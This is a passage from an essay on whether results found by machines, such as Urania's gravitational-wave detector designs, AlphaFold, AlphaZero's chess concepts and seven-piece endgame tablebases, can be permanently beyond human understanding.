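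The clearest gain is speed. Karahan and colleagues produce designs in minutes, while the usual process depends on years of expertise. They demonstrate the method on several separate structures and on complete broadband circuits. James (2025) describes applications such as 5G networks. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group at Princeton, said when the work appeared that people can't really understand the shapes, but that the shapes can work better than conventional ones. He also said human designers still have to correct some of the results.

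The gap in understanding here is fairly limited. Engineers know the equations that govern the fields, and they can calculate the current at any point in one of these shapes. They can use and check a shape, but they can't look at it and say what each piece of metal is for, or guess how to change it for a new frequency without running the search again. The group's later work seems to have gone into making the method more general, and nobody seems to have tried very hard to explain individual shapes. The lack of an explanation so far is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

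### Gravitational-wave detectors

People did try to explain the designs for gravitational-wave detectors. The LIGO observatories in the United States split a laser beam in two, send the halves along two perpendicular arms four kilometres long, and recombine them. A passing gravitational wave slightly stretches one arm and shortens the other, which changes the light that comes out.

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better detector layouts. *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025. Even ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, which are hard to search one at a time. The team instead simulated a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, with lasers feeding in at the edges. Making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a computer can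 move from one layout to another by gradually adjusting numbers. The smallest grid had up to 187 of these numbers and the largest 463.

Their program, Urania, ran a thousand searches in parallel and used about 1.5 million processor-hours. It also removed parts that made no difference to a design's sensitivity. The team compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so a new design couldn't outperform it merely because of better mirror settings.

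By the paper's total, Urania found 50 designs that beat the tuned Voyager, but the paper's counts for the four targets add up to 59. The best gains in simulated sensitivity were as follows:

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Largest gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
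| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

These are peak values. Averaged over its range, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive and the best neutron-star design 4.1 times. Even so, the effect on the number of events could be large. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, and so covers a volume about

4.1³ ≈ 69

times as large. Krenn and colleagues give 68.7 as the possible increase in the rate of detections. Nobody has built any of these detectors, and the comparison covers quantum noise and laser noise, with noise from heat in a separate analysis. The simulation can also mislead. When the team scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search often produced pathological ones.

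The team then analyzed several of the best designs and explained them. Most of these use two lasers instead of the usual one at the corner of the L. Each laser feeds one arm from the side, and the beams meet at a beam splitter in the corner. This arrangement responds to gravitational waves exactly as LIGO does but can use weaker lasers. The general-purpose design has two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

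The corner beam splitter also has two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the plain laser light has opposite signs at the two outputs, while the signal from the gravitational wave has the same sign at both. The general-purpose design closes one output with a mirror. The reflected laser light then cancels the remaining laser light, and the reflected signal adds to the remaining signal. Other designs leave both outputs open and use the spare laser light to amplify the signal and reduce quantum noise. Someone who follows this can adapt the trick to their own detector, so they understand it in the sense that the astronomer understands the planetary recipe.

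Rana Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that he would have called one of the designs ridiculous if a student had brought it to him, and the team needed months to see why it worked. The design sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. This turned out to reduce quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

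The physicists succeeded partly because Urania tested detectors in a simulation that people had written, where a mirror has only the properties in the program. Thompson's computer tested circuits on real silicon, so the circuits could depend on effects that nobody had listed. Any design Urania finds must work by physics that people already know, and so must the Princeton shapes if their simulations are right. These designs might still be too complicated to follow, but they are unlikely to depend on a concept that humans cannot understand. Machines that experiment on the world directly are a better place to look for such a concept.

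Urania's designs hardly improved for long periods, then jumped ahead when the search found a new strategy and exploited it. These jumps suggest that a design's advantage comes from a few separate tricks, which people can study one at a time. Krenn and colleagues have published the whole collection, including designs they haven't explained, so that others can look for more tricks.

### AlphaFold and the folding of proteins

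A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and his colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2021, predicts a protein's final shape from the order of its amino acids. In 2020 they entered it in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was about three times as large. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, and biologists use these predictions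 all the time.

Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions, and they can check one well by measuring the protein, though this may take months. AlphaFold also attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure. In later comparisons, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found that even predictions with very high confidence scores are sometimes wrong in details that matter for designing drugs, and they advise treating predictions as hypotheses.

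People know quite a lot about why AlphaFold works. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If a change from positive to negative charge at one position in the chain always comes with the opposite change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because they still attract each other after both changes. Biologists were using this clue before AlphaFold. But they don't have a set of rules, drawn from the network, that would let a person look at a new sequence and see roughly how it will fold.

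Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how odd it is that researchers can read every number in a neural network exactly, change any of them and repeat an experiment perfectly, which no biologist can do with a cell, and still not understand what the network does. AlphaFold 2 has roughly 93 million of these numbers.

In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold candidate shapes without any information about related proteins, and its confidence scores separated accurate shapes from inaccurate ones well. They concluded that it had learned something like the physical energy of a shape, and that it uses related proteins mainly to find a good starting point for its search. The same year, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested whether such programs also reveal the path a protein takes as it folds. The programs did worse than a trivial method based on facts such as the length of the chain.

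A 2025 study by Matthew Masters and colleagues gives more reason for caution. They took proteins that hold a smaller molecule in a pocket and altered the pocket on a computer so that it should no longer hold anything. AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold that also handles such molecules, often put the molecule in the same place anyway. Such a program may partly be reproducing pairs of proteins and molecules from its training data, which is an example of what Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

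Two gaps in understanding are easy to confuse here: how AlphaFold's network works and how proteins fold. Biophysicists study folding by other means and understand it in outline, and AlphaFold was never meant to explain it. *The Industrialization of Research* classes AlphaFold as an advanced instrument because people chose the problem, the architecture and the training objective. Nothing suggests that either gap is permanent. But AlphaFold's success shows how much people can benefit from an answer in familiar terms (here, the positions of atoms) even when they can't follow how a machine arrived at it.

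### Playing against something better

Chess programs surpassed humans much earlier than any scientific system did. Carter reports that the World Computer Chess Championship was held for the last time in October 2024 because the organisers saw no research value in making unbeatable programs stronger. The best human players now study with these programs and are stronger than any earlier generation. They often can't explain the programs' moves, but they trust them because the programs win.

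A program can have a long record of winning and still have a serious weakness that ordinary play doesn't expose. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The program learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then to surround the ring, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against strong settings of KataGo, although it otherwise played poorly. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Millions of ordinary games had not exposed this weakness, and later attempts to remove it through training have only partly worked.

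Lisa Schut and colleagues tested what people can learn from such programs. They used AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. They circulated their study in 2023 and published it in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

AlphaZero's network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and her colleagues looked for combinations of those numbers that were consistently higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected. They treated each combination as a possible concept, then discarded most of them with two tests. The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept it only if this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. The second test was whether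 the concept was new to people, and they judged this by checking whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

Four leading grandmasters each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, with four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied positions alongside the moves AlphaZero preferred, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set, with gains ranging from 6 percentage points (one more position out of sixteen) to 42 (five more out of twelve).

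That is encouraging but not strong evidence. If the lesson had made no difference and each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. An answer also counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters might have learned what kind of move to expect without seeing why it was good.

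No one put the concepts into words either. The players learned from examples, and the study measured only whether they could handle new examples. By Hills's standard, that ability is part of understanding, but so is being able to explain the idea to someone else.

The study's first test kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples. If AlphaZero had any concepts that humans can't understand, this test could have removed them before a grandmaster saw them. So the study shows that people can probably learn some of what AlphaZero has found, but it doesn't measure how much they can't.

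Evidence from Go covers many more people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before. The improvement was still there in positions where a player had departed from earlier games, so players hadn't only memorised the program's openings. They still can't explain everything the programs do, but their understanding changed within a few years.

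### Chess endings with no story

In this field, the strongest candidate for a result that no human can ever understand is the endgame tablebase, which lists the outcomes of chess positions with only a few pieces, assuming best play by both sides. A computer builds it backwards, starting by marking every checkmate. It then marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every available move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The computer repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

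Anyone can understand that procedure and check an entry by comparing it with the entries one move later. People can do without the smallest tables. The table for two kings and one white pawn covers 24 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 196,608 cases, allowing for symmetry, and a beginner can replace most of them with a few rules. For example, White wins with a pawn on d4 and a king on c6, d6 or e6, no matter whose turn it is, unless Black can take the pawn at once.

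There are about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces. The standard table, which volunteers completed in 2018, takes up about 18 terabytes. Some of its wins need more than 500 perfect moves. By 1991 Lewis Stiller had found a six-piece ending that takes well over 200 moves to win. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through it and wrote, "The moves are beyond comprehension." He thought a grandmaster would do no better in such an ending than someone who had learned chess the day before. For most of the win the pieces seem to drift about without making progress, and then the position is suddenly decided.

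Tablebases are useful. Players and programs consult them, and the tables have corrected some old beliefs. For more than a century, experts thought that a king and knight could usually draw against a king and two bishops. In the 1980s a table by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories showed that the bishops generally win.

People have also learned from the tables. In the late 1970s the American champion Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook whose moves came from an earlier table by Thompson. Experts regarded this as a routine win, but the table's defensive moves were ones no human would play, and Browne failed to win within the fifty moves the rules allow. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again and won on the fiftieth move. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books of principles he had drawn from the five-piece tables.

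Nobody has done this for Stiller's ending, and it may be impossible. But it isn't clear that there is anything left to understand. Someone who asks why White wins can get a complete answer in the form of a list of White's moves and what happens after each reply. The list is enormous, but every step is plain, as with the proof about Pythagorean triples. People want a shorter reason, a plan with stages. Among hundreds of trillions of positions, some will have very long wins, just as some people in a large enough crowd will share a birthday and a surname, and there may be no further reason why these particular positions do.

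If so, the ending doesn't meet the definition of permanent incomprehensibility, which requires that there be something to understand. No one else has an understanding of the ending that the grandmaster lacks. The computer doesn't understand it either, since it only looks up the next move.

A short program can generate all 18 terabytes of data from the rules of chess, but this compression helps a player no more than the one-sentence description of a trillion-line proof helps a reader.

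A better test would be how well a machine can play these endings without the seven-piece table. Modern chess programs use networks roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than the table, and they play most such endings well. Much of the table must therefore follow from regularities that a network of that size can hold. The programs still make mistakes, and the strangest wins may not follow from these regularities.

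Suppose, though, that someone trained a small network to play Stiller's ending perfectly from any starting position, with very little searching ahead. The network would have to contain some pattern that Krabbé and the grandmasters missed. Researchers could then try to extract the pattern and teach it, as Schut and her colleagues did with AlphaZero's concepts. If many strong players worked at it for years and still couldn't play the ending, it would be the first good candidate in chess for a pattern that people cannot learn.
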